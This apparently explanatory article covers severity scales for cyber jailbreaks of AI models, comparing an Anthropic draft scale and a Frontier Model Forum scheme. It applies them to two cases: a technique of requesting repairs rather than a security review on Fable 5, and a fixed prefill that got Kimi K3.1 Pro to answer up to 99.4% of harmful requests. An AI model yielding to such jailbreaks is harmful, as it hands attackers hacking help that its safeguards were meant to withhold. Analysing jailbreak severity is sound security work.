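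Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks after Fable 5 returned. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
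- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can learn the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

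Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used Java software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a similar scheme. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. The Forum's scheme grades jailbreaks by the capability gained, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria clearly distinguish Amazon's technique from the fixed text that FAR.AI placed at the start of Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers.

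| Criterion | Amazon's technique on Fable 5 | FAR.AI's prefill on Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gained | Little or none, by Anthropic's tests, because weaker models could do the same | Potentially large, because the model's hacking ability is comparable to that of Mythos 5 |
| Scope | Finding some software flaws, and one exploit demonstration | Up to 99.4% of harmful requests, with success in every domain tested |
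| Ease of use | Easy, if asking for repairs instead of a security review is enough | Easy for anyone running the model, because the same short text works each time |

Both jailbreaks are easy to use, so the difference in severity comes from the other two criteria. The Amazon technique would get a low grade if Anthropic's tests are right, though it led to a government ban. The Kimi prefill would get a much higher grade, and Moonshot can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

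The grade for capability gain depends on what else attackers can use. On Moonshot's own hacking test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If attackers can already get the same help from the DeepSeek model, a jailbreak of Kimi adds little and deserves a lower grade. Kimi's availability would lower the grade of a DeepSeek jailbreak in the same way. Both jailbreaks could then be graded as minor, even though attackers would keep nearly the same abilities unless both were fixed.
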